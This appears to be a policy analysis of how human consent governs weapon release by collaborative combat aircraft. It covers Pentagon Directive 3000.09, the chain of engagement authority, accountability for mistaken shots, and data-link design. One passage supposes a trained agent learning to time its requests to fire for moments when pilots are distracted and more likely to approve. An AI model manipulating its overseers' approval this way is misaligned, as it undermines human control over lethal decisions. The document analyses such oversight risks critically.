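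A pilot can also select several aircraft at once. The directive's example of a specific target group is a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The CCA can then decide which aircraft in the group to attack first.

Consent to attack any hostile aircraft in a box on the map is different, because the pilot has described a kind of target and left the CCA to find examples. Under the directive, a general class of targets, or a specific type such as one model of aircraft, is not a specific target group. A CCA with this permission would be an autonomous weapon, even if the box was small and the permission lasted five minutes. That would not make it illegal or contrary to policy, but it would need both reviews or a waiver.

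#### When the approved formation scatters

The boundary between a group and a class becomes unclear as aircraft move. Suppose the pilot approves a flight of four enemy fighters as targets. A minute later, two turn north, another dives out of radar coverage and the last heads home. Two new aircraft then arrive in the same airspace.

If the group consists of those four aircraft, the pilot's selection still covers each of them wherever it goes. The CCA then has to keep track of which is which. When its radar picks up an aircraft near where the diving fighter vanished, the software has to determine whether it is the same one. If the software is wrong, the CCA may attack an aircraft that nobody selected.

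If the group is instead defined as the formation, the selection ends when the formation breaks up, and the CCA needs permission again. This is safer, but enemy pilots could cancel the permission by scattering, which they are likely to do as soon as they notice a threat. The controlling pilot would then get a new request at one of the busiest moments of the fight.

The directive does not specify which reading applies or how long a selection lasts. Under either reading, the CCA should not attack the two newcomers, since no operator selected them. But a CCA that treated every similar aircraft nearby as part of the flight would in practice be attacking a class of targets, even if its display still showed a single approved group.

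The requirement to stay within the operator's intentions offers a way to handle this. Engineers could make consent to attack an aircraft expire whenever the CCA loses track of the target for more than a few seconds. Whoever set that time limit would decide how much of the identification a pilot delegates with each approval.

#### Self-defence by an aircraft with nobody aboard

In a self-defence mode, a CCA could fire at an attacker that no operator had selected. It would then be an autonomous weapon, but the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles might mean it did not need the senior review. To qualify, the CCA would have to be operator-supervised, be defending a deployed uncrewed vehicle, and target only materiel.

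An incoming missile or an enemy drone is clearly materiel, but the directive does not settle whether a crewed fighter is. It leaves the definition of "materiel" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, where the word covers military equipment in general. Read literally, this includes a fighter jet. But destroying the jet may well kill the pilot, and a reader who takes "materiel targets" to mean targets without people in them would exclude it.

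The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is also looser than the one for crewed platforms. A weapon that protects a crewed aircraft must be for local defence against a "time-critical or saturation" attack, but the clause on uncrewed vehicles contains neither condition. It would be odd for policy to give a machine more freedom to shoot in defence of an empty aircraft than in defence of a pilot, particularly as the Air Force wants CCAs partly because it can accept losing them. The difference may be an accident of drafting.

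The scope of the exemption also depends on what counts as "defending". At long range, almost any enemy fighter that can reach a CCA with a missile threatens it. If the CCA could fire before the fighter attacked, self-defence would cover much of ordinary air combat, and reviewers would have little left to assess. A narrower reading, which allows the CCA to respond only to an attack already under way, fits the exemption's purpose better.

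Supervision is another obstacle because the operator must be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, which is difficult if the enemy jams the data link or the attack lasts only seconds. However, the definition refers to what the system is *designed* to let operators do, so a service could argue that a CCA with a working stop button still qualifies as supervised when jamming makes the button useless.

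If the CCA fires to protect the controlling pilot's fighter rather than itself, the stricter exemption for crewed platforms applies. That exemption includes "networked defense", so the weapon does not have to be on the aircraft it protects.

### The update that the president ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

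By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published an updated directive. It may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without making it public. The 2023 text was still the latest available version, and nobody outside the government could tell what, if anything, had changed.

The memorandum is vague about what officials might change. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean shorter reviews or more exemptions. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not order the Pentagon to abolish the senior reviews or drop the phrase about human judgment.

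The memorandum could also affect companies that write mission autonomy software. It requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which military personnel depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Experts interviewed for *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) traced the memorandum to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the AI company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any of these general-purpose models inside an autonomous weapon.

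### What Congress has enacted and proposed

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced by AGORA, requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a directive that replaces it. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The main text must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

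This law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers but does not let Congress block them. A weapon could be in use for almost a month before the committees heard about its waiver. The law covers only waivers, so the Pentagon would not have to notify them if it decided a CCA's self-defence mode fell within an exemption.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going much further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, which would write the directive's review process into law so that the Pentagon could no longer remove it by revising its own policy. The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add more specific requirements, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection.

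If a CCA fired at the wrong target, investigators could use such records to compare what the software had detected with what the pilot had seen, and work out which had made the mistake. The draft would also create an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For example, if a CCA requested permission to attack a friendly aircraft and was refused, other units could learn from the repository that their aircraft might have the same fault.

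The committee's text would not forbid autonomous weapons as such, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon and, NOTUS reports, from using it to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

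The committee based much of its draft on a bill from Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. A strict reading of this requirement could rule out an autonomous CCA that continued to attack after losing its data link.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Supporters of the change are concerned about AI that generates target lists. A pilot who approves a target from such a list may be relying on a selection that software made before takeoff.

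The waiver law is already in force, but the status of the fiscal 2027 provisions is unclear. The Senate bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and the two chambers must agree on a single text before any of it can bind the Pentagon.

### The dispute over speed

A week after the president signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). An ally might respond by restricting American access to its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident. If the Pentagon spent less time on testing, an enemy might also find it easier to manipulate a weapon into attacking the wrong target.

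This is a serious concern for CCAs. In a war with China, they would probably operate from or near allied territory, with allied aircraft flying nearby. An enemy that learned to make a friendly aircraft look hostile could use the same trick against every CCA running the same software. In his letter, Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat, and whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him later that month. No new text existed for him to criticise, so he was warning about what an update might do.

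The administration argues that delay is dangerous too. The White House blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and argues that rivals are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could make a policy outdated within six months. A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force made a similar argument about "a slow-moving bureaucracy" facing "a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

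The Pentagon is also reorganising to move faster, and plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. In a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the project's leaders wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

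Little public evidence suggests that the directive's senior reviews have slowed anything down. No weapon had needed one by 2019, and a CCA that attacks only the targets its operator selects does not need one now. The expectation of a long process could still discourage companies and services from proposing autonomous weapons, which would be hard to detect. That would be a reason to speed up the reviews, but not to remove a pilot's consent from a CCA, because keeping that consent does not stop the Air Force from fielding the aircraft.

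Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revision, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He thought Congress should write into law that humans have a central role in decisions about force. An October 2026 report by congressional auditors gives some reason to be less trusting. Officials told the auditors that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Directive 3000.09 relies on the same AI principles, so its protection depends on whether program offices apply them.

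### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement that most want. The United States has generally preferred voluntary principles and national policies such as Directive 3000.09 to a new treaty. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

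The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. Negotiators who adopted the ban on targeting people would have to decide whether a missile fired at a crewed fighter targets a machine or a person, a question the Pentagon's self-defence exemption also raises. A new agreement would bind only the countries that joined it.

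## Who in the chain of command may authorise a shot, and who answers for it?

The Air Force has promised that a human operator will decide on every CCA weapon release, but the promise doesn't specify the operator's rank, location or service. With crewed fighters, several people share the power to authorise a shot, from the theatre commander down to the pilot. A CCA cannot hold this authority, so each of its shots needs a person in the chain with the power to approve it.

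### From the theatre commander to the cockpit

The defense secretary approves standing rules of engagement for all US forces. The joint force commander, who leads every US unit in an operation, can add rules for a particular mission, such as a ban on firing beyond visual range or across an international border. Pilots usually find these rules in the special instructions that accompany the daily schedule of air missions.

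The joint force commander holds engagement authority, the power to permit an attack on a particular aircraft or missile. The commander normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who runs air and missile defence across the theatre. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), this officer is normally also the head of the air component, who plans the offensive missions.

The area air defence commander can delegate engagement authority further down, to regional or sector commanders or to a control and reporting centre, a ground station that tracks aircraft and directs fighters. When aircraft are hard to identify, that centre may be the lowest level with that authority, in which case fighter pilots have to wait for its permission.

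A radar aircraft can do many of the ground centre's jobs, including identifying hostile aircraft and assigning fighters to engage them. It may also carry a small staff who can redirect forces on the air commander's behalf. NATO's airspace control doctrine now lists these aircraft among its identification authorities. Below the controllers, a flight lead divides the targets among a few fighters. Each pilot then decides whether to fire and can decline a shot that a controller has cleared.

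The authority to shoot moves up and down this chain. Before a war, a commander may keep it at a high level so that a junior officer does not start one by accident, then delegate it once the fighting begins. Who holds it can also depend on the target. Short-range missile crews on the ground may be free to shoot at cruise missiles and drones, while a sector commander or someone more senior decides whether to shoot at crewed aircraft. Commanders could apply the same division to CCAs.

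The Air Force prefers to leave decisions to people close to the fight. Its counterair manual quotes a history of the war in Afghanistan, where live video let distant headquarters intervene in individual attacks. Approvals slowed down, and some fast-moving targets escaped. The manual concludes that such close control is seldom suitable for air combat. This favours letting a nearby pilot authorise a CCA's shots. But senior officers hold back partly because they trust the crew, which a CCA doesn't have.

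### Identify, commit, engage

US joint doctrine divides authority over an air target into three powers. Identification authority is the power to label a track friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. Commit authority is the power to prepare an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept. Only engagement authority covers the attack itself, and the decision to engage remains separate even when one unit holds all three powers.

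This division suits CCAs well. A pilot could let a CCA commit, which means flying towards an unknown aircraft and taking up a firing position, but keep the decision to engage. Even this limited delegation could start a fight, because the other pilot may take the manoeuvre for the start of an attack and shoot in self-defence.

Pilots and controllers use different words on the radio for identification and permission. The ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), the US services' shared vocabulary, defines a "bogey" as a contact whose identity is unknown. A "bandit" is a positively identified enemy, but the word does not imply permission to attack. A "hostile" is an enemy that pilots may fire on under the rules of engagement. If a CCA's software put bandits and hostiles in one category, it could request consent for a shot that nobody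 in the chain had the power to approve.

### What positive identification requires

Positive identification relies on evidence about the aircraft itself, such as a visual sighting, a radar match, a reply to electronic interrogation or a track that began at an enemy airfield. A missing reply is weaker evidence, because a friendly aircraft's equipment can fail.

The Air Force's manual distinguishes three levels of combat identification. The first establishes whether an aircraft is friendly, enemy or neutral, the second its type, and the third its intent. The first level does not distinguish an enemy transport from an enemy bomber, but the rules of engagement may allow an attack on only one of them. A newer edition, published in June 2023, changed one word in the definition of combat identification, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

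Forces can also identify aircraft by their behaviour. Under procedural identification, an aircraft that keeps to an agreed route and altitude counts as friendly, while one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nobody can identify it another way. A damaged fighter taking the shortest way home could also break those rules.

Another method, formation assessment, assigns one aircraft's identity to others that appear to be flying with it. Joint doctrine calls this "guilt by association" and warns that it increases the risk of attacking friendly aircraft. A CCA would make the same error if it added a newcomer to an approved flight.

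The joint force commander approves the criteria for all these methods, and staff can set them out as a logic tree. Software can follow a logic tree faster and more consistently than a tired controller. Somebody has to turn the criteria into numbers, such as how closely a radar return must match an enemy type. Loosening that threshold lets fewer enemies through but causes more mistaken attacks. Joint doctrine leaves the trade-off to the commander, who may accept weaker identification during a mass attack. If engineers fix the threshold in a CCA's software before the war, they make part of the commander's decision without knowing the circumstances.

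### Weapons free, tight and hold

Commanders also control fire by setting a weapons control status. They use it mainly for missile crews on land and at sea, and the rules of engagement still apply.

| Status | What forces may fire at | If an aircraft remains unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Anything not identified as friendly | They may attack it |
| Tight | Only targets identified as hostile | They must identify it as hostile first |
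| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | They may attack it only under one of those exceptions |

Even a weapons control status of "tight" permits attacks on a whole class of targets. A missile crew applies it with their own judgment, but a CCA that treated it as consent to fire could attack any track labelled hostile, which would make it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. To remain semi-autonomous, the CCA should treat the status only as a limit on the shots a pilot can approve. The software could then enforce that limit on the pilot, for example by blocking an ordinary attack when the status is "hold".

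Self-defence needs its own instructions. US unit commanders always have the right and the duty to defend their units. In its doctrine on protecting forces, the US Air Force notes that self-defence may or may not include defending others, and that special instructions normally settle this. For a CCA, those instructions would have to state whether saving an uncrewed aircraft justifies killing an enemy pilot.

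### When the controlling pilot consents

In the simplest arrangement, the pilot who directs the CCA authorises its shots. In one air combat exercise, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, uncrewed jets related to CCAs. The U.S. Air Force wrote that such aircraft allow operators to keep "strategic and ethical oversight", which could mean approving each shot or only supervising the mission.

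A controlling pilot must receive engagement authority from higher command before delegating it to a CCA. If the sector commander has kept that authority, the CCA's request for consent goes to the pilot and then to a controller, and the answer returns the same way. An order to stop must also pass along the chain. "Abort" is the standard call for ending an attack before weapons release, and a human wingman who hears it on the radio can obey at once. If only the pilot can relay the order to the CCA, the CCA may fire while the pilot is busy.

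The advantage is that one person knows what the CCA is doing and can judge the proposed shot in the context of the rest of the fight. That person is also the busiest, and may be under attack at the time.

### When a radar aircraft consents

In the Australian missile test, an operator aboard an E-7A consented to the shot while a Super Hornet flew with the MQ-28 and supplied the target data. Controllers have long cleared crewed fighters to fire, but the pilot still has to choose to launch and can hold fire if the situation has changed. Once a controller consents to a CCA's shot, the software can launch as soon as the geometry is right, without a second human decision.

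Designers could give the crew of the nearby fighter a veto. In its account of the Australian test, Boeing does not say whether the Super Hornet's crew had one. A veto works only if the fighter's crew know that the controller has consented and have time to object. It could also create a conflict if the person with engagement authority wants a shot that the fighter's crew want to stop. Since it is easier to get another chance to fire than to recall a missile, the CCA should obey whoever tells it to hold fire.

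CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* argues that who should control CCAs depends on the mission. It favours the mission leader when a fight changes quickly, and a command centre when commanders need to concentrate many aircraft on one objective. In its example, F-35s and CCAs are hunting enemy fighters when a command post learns of an attack on a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The commander sends the CCAs to defend it and leaves the F-35s to continue at greater risk. The F-35 pilots, who had been controlling the CCAs, may then be too far away to judge the CCAs' shots.

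### When control passes to another service

The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps plan to pass control of drones to one another, as they already do with crewed aircraft. According to the ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), the controllers who manage an air battle may come from any of the three services. A fighter pilot who changes controllers remembers earlier instructions and can question new ones, but designers have to specify which earlier instructions a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) retains.

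Suppose a Marine pilot approves an attack on one track, and an Air Force controller takes over the CCA while it is still flying into range. If the pilot's consent remains valid, the CCA may fire while under the control of someone who never approved the shot and may not know about it. The safer rule is to end consent at the handover and require the new controller's approval. This takes time, and an enemy could benefit from the pause, but it leaves one identifiable person answerable for each launch.

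The CCA's software also has to check which permissions the new controller holds. The Marine pilot may have had engagement authority while the Air Force controller has only commit authority. If the software gave every valid login the same permissions, a handover could give someone a power that the area air defence commander had withheld.

Handing control of a CCA to an ally would be harder still. Countries in a coalition can have different rules of engagement, and some bar their forces from certain operations. The American code book also marks words that mean something different in NATO's vocabulary. An ally's controller might approve a shot that is lawful under that country's rules but outside the limits Americans had set in the software.

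### One shot, several decisions

In a hypothetical case, a CCA shoots down an airliner that strayed from its route during a war. A controller on a radar aircraft had labelled it hostile because it was outside the air corridor and did not answer the radio. A fighter pilot saw that label and consented to the attack. Before takeoff, a mission planner had set the CCA to accept identifications from other aircraft without checking them against its own sensors. A company engineer had written the software that offered this setting, and a general had approved the identification criteria.

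Only the pilot consented to the shot, but the pilot may have had the least chance to discover the mistake. The controller did not decide to attack and may have expected the pilot to look for more evidence. The planner and the engineer knew nothing about this aircraft. Each of the four could reasonably have relied on somebody else to catch the mistake.

When several people share a decision to fire, it can be hard to hold any of them criminally responsible, even if no software took part. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots had flown past to identify them and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. Controllers aboard a radar plane had earlier tracked the Black Hawks as friendly but did not warn the pilots. The Air Force court-martialled one officer from the radar plane, who was acquitted, and dropped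 the criminal charges against one of the pilots, and nobody went to prison. Collaborative combat aircraft would add planners and engineers to the people who share the decision.

### Teammate, subordinate or weapon

Air Force officials usually describe CCAs as members of a team. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft* refers to "crewed-uncrewed teaming" and explains that FQ stands for an uncrewed fighter. The fighter designation gives a CCA the same basic mission as a fighter without giving it any of a fighter pilot's authority. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said it was possibly "just symbolic".

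Teaming helps divide the work, because a pilot can give a CCA a task and expect it to adapt instead of directing each movement. CSIS analysts go further and suggest building "mission command" into CCAs' algorithms. Mission command is the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and trusting them to work out how. The analysts want CCAs to show initiative within the limits of the mission.

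Treating a CCA as a subordinate is reasonable for searching an area or avoiding a missile, but misleading when the task is to kill someone. Mission command works among people partly because subordinates understand the purpose of an order, can refuse an unlawful one and may face punishment for abusing the freedom they are given. Software can follow a rule against attacking airliners, but a court cannot hold it accountable for breaking that rule.

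For legal purposes a CCA is equipment. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, people must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm, and they cannot hand these duties to a weapon. The Pentagon's principles for AI likewise keep personnel responsible for how they develop and use it. The pilot can therefore assign tasks to a CCA as to a teammate, but cannot transfer any of the blame to it.

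### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would control

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would change who buys drones and who trains people to use them. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, promising to "fuse procurement with operations" so that troops and engineers could improve equipment together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also ordered new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice for the first permanent commander, a four-star officer, by 7 January 2027.

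According to the November memo that Vincent obtained, the command's approved mission is to integrate the military's efforts with industry's and to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. That mission does not transfer engagement authority to the command. In a war, the joint force commander and the area air defence commander would presumably still decide who may approve a shot. A precedent is US Special Operations Command, which buys equipment and trains troops, as a service does, while regional commanders usually direct those troops in operations.

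It is unclear whether the new command will take over CCAs or leave them with the Air Force and Navy. If it takes them over, it could influence engagements by choosing the software, setting its default limits and writing the training for operators. A theatre commander would then have authority over a CCA's shots but might depend on the new command to change how the aircraft requests consent.

### Lawyers review the weapon before anyone fires it

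Lawyers review a new weapon long before a pilot uses it. The United States has conducted these reviews as a matter of policy since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton, 2026, *Winning by the Rules*), and Pentagon Directive 5000.01 now requires them. The lawyers determine whether forces could use the weapon lawfully, while the senior officials who apply Directive 3000.09 check whether it meets Pentagon policy.

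A weapon that passes legal review can still be used unlawfully. A missile that can hit a fighter accurately is a lawful weapon, but a pilot can still fire it unlawfully at an airliner. The review is most useful for a CCA if the lawyers also examine how the aircraft identifies targets and the conditions in which it becomes unreliable, so that commanders can keep it out of them.

Software that learns from data makes this review harder. Wood and Hamilton note that armed forces will want to retrain their models on fresh data from the war, and that even a small change in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. Testing one version may take longer than building the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review can run alongside development. This could catch a bad design early and cheaply. But the companies could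 ignore the advice, so officials with the power to reject a weapon would still be needed.

### Who can fairly take the blame

Military law offers two main ways to hold a commander responsible. The first covers the commander's own acts, such as ordering an unlawful attack or recklessly using a weapon known to be unsafe. The second, command responsibility, covers crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Command responsibility is hard to apply to CCAs because software cannot commit a crime. A mistaken shot is also often not a crime, since most war crimes require intent or recklessness. A commander who took reasonable care might therefore face no charge even if a CCA killed a hundred civilians.

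The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that highly autonomous weapons would leave nobody we could fairly blame. He held that a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each wrongful death. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the military about the weapon's limits, or if the weapon learned its behaviour after they handed it over. Blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of its own choices, and punishing a machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

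Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) argue in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that accountability deters people from causing harm, and that an autonomous weapon can act as a "moral buffer" between people and their responsibility. On this view, a gap in accountability would do damage even before an accident, because commanders who expect no blame may take less care.

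In 2013, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied to critics of autonomous weapons that people remain accountable even when no human controls a particular engagement, because someone programs the weapon and someone decides to use it. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into crowded airspace has made a choice that a court can judge, much as it could judge a decision to shell a town without knowing who was there. Sparrow had anticipated this reply and accepted that armies might assign the risk to the commander, but considered it unfair to blame a person for a choice the machine had made.

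Blaming the commander for the decision to use the weapon is fair if the commander knew how often it failed and was free to refuse it, but that may not amount to blame for the killing itself. If the testers reported one mistaken identification in ten thousand and the true rate was one in fifty, the fault lies with the testers or whoever approved their work. Schmitt's reply is therefore strongest when the military keeps good records of what each person knew, and weakest when a weapon fails in a way nobody could have foreseen.

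Release consent appears to remove Sparrow's problem from CCAs, because a person approves each attack, but it makes another problem more likely. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator barely controlled it. She compared the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

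One of Elish's cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

A controlling pilot could be blamed for a software error in the same way. The CCA might mislabel a target with high confidence, give the pilot a few seconds to approve the shot, and record the approval. Investigators would have a clear log of who consented but might have much less evidence about why the software was wrong, so the pilot's consent would mainly serve to identify someone to punish.

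Pilots should still answer for shots they had a real chance to judge. A pilot who ignored a warning or approved a target without looking at it deserves blame. For other mistakes, a fair investigation would start with what the pilot could see, how long the pilot had to decide and whether the pilot could realistically have refused. It would then examine the roles of the controller who supplied the identification, the commander who set the rules and the officials who accepted the software.

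## How does permission to fire reach the aircraft, and what happens when the link fails?

The button a pilot presses to fire a fighter's own missile is wired to the weapon, but consent to a CCA's shot is sent as a message to another aircraft, where software has to receive it, match it to the right target and act on it. An error at any of these steps can change what the pilot has in effect approved.

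In November 2022, before choosing any aircraft, Air Force officials described how they planned to give a CCA permission to fire. In DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel imagined an airman telling a CCA "live, live, die", meaning it should spare two potential targets and destroy the third. Major General Scott Jobe expected a pilot flying nearby to designate the target on a screen or press a button, "at least early on". He compared the CCA to an extension of the fighter's weapons bay. Jobe said some electronic attacks might also need a person's approval, because they could do as much damage as a missile.

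Jobe said the human would be "on the loop" and later "in or on the loop", although a pilot who picks a track and orders an attack on it is in the loop. Kunkel's example doesn't cover a fourth aircraft that appears after the pilot has said "live, live, die". The CCA's response to it depends on a default that somebody wrote into its software.

### Software sold separately

The Air Force owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the standard that connects a CCA's mission autonomy to the rest of the aircraft, and all mission software must comply with it. Separate flight software handles takeoff, landing and preplanned routes. In February 2026, the Air Force confirmed it was working with two mission software suppliers, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).

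Collins, part of the defence company RTX, flew its Sidekick software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A. Shield AI's Hivemind flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A. Aerospace America reported that during one flight, the YFQ-44A's flight software flew the aircraft to the test area, Hivemind carried out a series of tasks, and Anduril's own mission software then repeated them.

The A-GRA standard lets the Air Force replace a weak software product without replacing the aircraft, as Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys Open Autonomy System* explains. One airframe may therefore run several suppliers' software, and each product has to treat a pilot's consent the same way. A-GRA could standardise the format of the approval message, but each supplier would still have to program what happens when an approval arrives late or refers to a track that the CCA has lost.

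A safer design would put the consent check in a separate piece of code between the mission software and the weapon, so that changing suppliers would not change the check. Public descriptions of A-GRA do not show whether the Air Force has done this.

They also don't show how much of Sidekick or Hivemind is scripted, with rules written by engineers, and how much is learned from data or simulated practice. At Eglin, testers flew both scripted agents and agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, but on XQ-58s standing in for CCAs. The best public evidence about the CCAs themselves comes from Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a YFQ-42A. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), he describes an agent's behaviour as the output of a trained model and warns that agents may not follow scripts.

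Search saw this on the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold a set altitude and speed and choose its own turns to stay inside an area on a map. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. He argues that operators should nevertheless judge a surprising action on its merits, because agents are meant to find unexpected solutions. That is good advice for tactics, but a consent check should always behave as expected, and engineers can script it even if the tactics are learned.

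### From a track to a launch

Public sources confirm the outline of how permission to fire reaches the aircraft, but most of the details needed to judge how reliable the process is have to be inferred from what such a system requires.

| Step | Public | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor track | The YFQ-44A took in a target track before its July 2026 shot | How the software combines tracks from several aircraft |
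| Proposal | Test agents at Eglin had to request permission before simulated shots | Whether the CCAs' software makes the same kind of request |
| Message over the data link | Testers checked that the YFQ-42A carried out operator commands precisely | What the message contains, and how the CCA handles late or repeated ones |
| Cockpit display | An F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 with a tablet | What evidence the pilot sees about a target |
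| Pilot's response | Air Force policy requires a human decision to release a weapon | How long an approval lasts, and what happens without an answer |
| Authentication | Directive 3000.09 requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering | How the CCA verifies the sender and the sender's authority |
| Weapon-safety checks | The directive requires safety engineering | Which conditions block a launch, and which computer checks them |
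| Launch | Both American types have fired an AIM-120 | Whether the pilot can cancel until the missile leaves |

The first problem is making sure the CCA attacks the aircraft the pilot approved. Computers usually identify each tracked aircraft by a number. If the fighter and the CCA number their tracks separately, or the software swaps two numbers when two aircraft cross paths, the pilot may approve an attack on one aircraft and the CCA may attack another. To guard against this, the approval could include the target's position, speed and heading, and the CCA could hold fire if they did not match its own data.

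A request to fire can influence the pilot through its timing as well as its content. An agent trained by trial and error to win fights, with simulated pilots approving or refusing its requests, might learn to ask when pilots are most likely to approve, such as when another threat is distracting them. Nobody has reported this in a CCA, but requiring the agent to ask permission would not prevent it.

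Messages can also arrive late or in the wrong order. A pilot might approve a shot and cancel it two seconds later. If jamming delays the approval until after the cancellation arrives, a badly designed CCA could treat the approval as the pilot's latest instruction. Numbering the messages would solve this. Major McMullen, whose team ran the Eglin tests, said creating the agents had been easier than integrating them with older hardware and data links.

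After a simulated fight in which fighter pilots worked with XQ-58s, the team recommended how the cockpit should show the software's planned actions. This matters because a symbol can look the same whether its data are one second old or twenty. A pilot using a tablet may also have to match its symbols with those on the fighter's own displays. If a list of targets re-sorts as new threats appear, the pilot may tap the wrong one.

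Next, the CCA has to verify that the approval is genuine. Encryption can prevent an enemy from reading or forging a message, but the enemy might still record a real approval and retransmit it later. A time stamp or a single-use code would defeat this. The CCA also has to check what each sender may approve, because someone authorised to launch the aircraft should not be able to fire its missiles. The U.S. Air Force's 2026 briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* shows maintenance crews launching the aircraft, command centres monitoring it and several types of platform directing its tactics.

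The weapon-safety checks probably include whether the missile is ready, the bay doors are open and the aircraft is within safe launch limits. They protect the CCA from its own weapon, and all of them could pass even if the CCA were aiming at an airliner.

### When the pilot does not answer

Suppose a CCA requests permission to attack ten targets during a mission. The pilot approves five, refuses two, and does not answer the other three requests. The CCA attacks five targets if it treats no answer as a refusal, but eight if it treats no answer as permission to continue, including three that nobody approved. The pilot's actions and the rules of engagement are the same in both cases.

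Requests to the pilot will probably often go unanswered. Search writes that a pilot flying at maximum speed to intercept an enemy may be able to send a command only once every five minutes. An unanswered request could also mean that the message never arrived, or that the pilot saw it and wanted more time.

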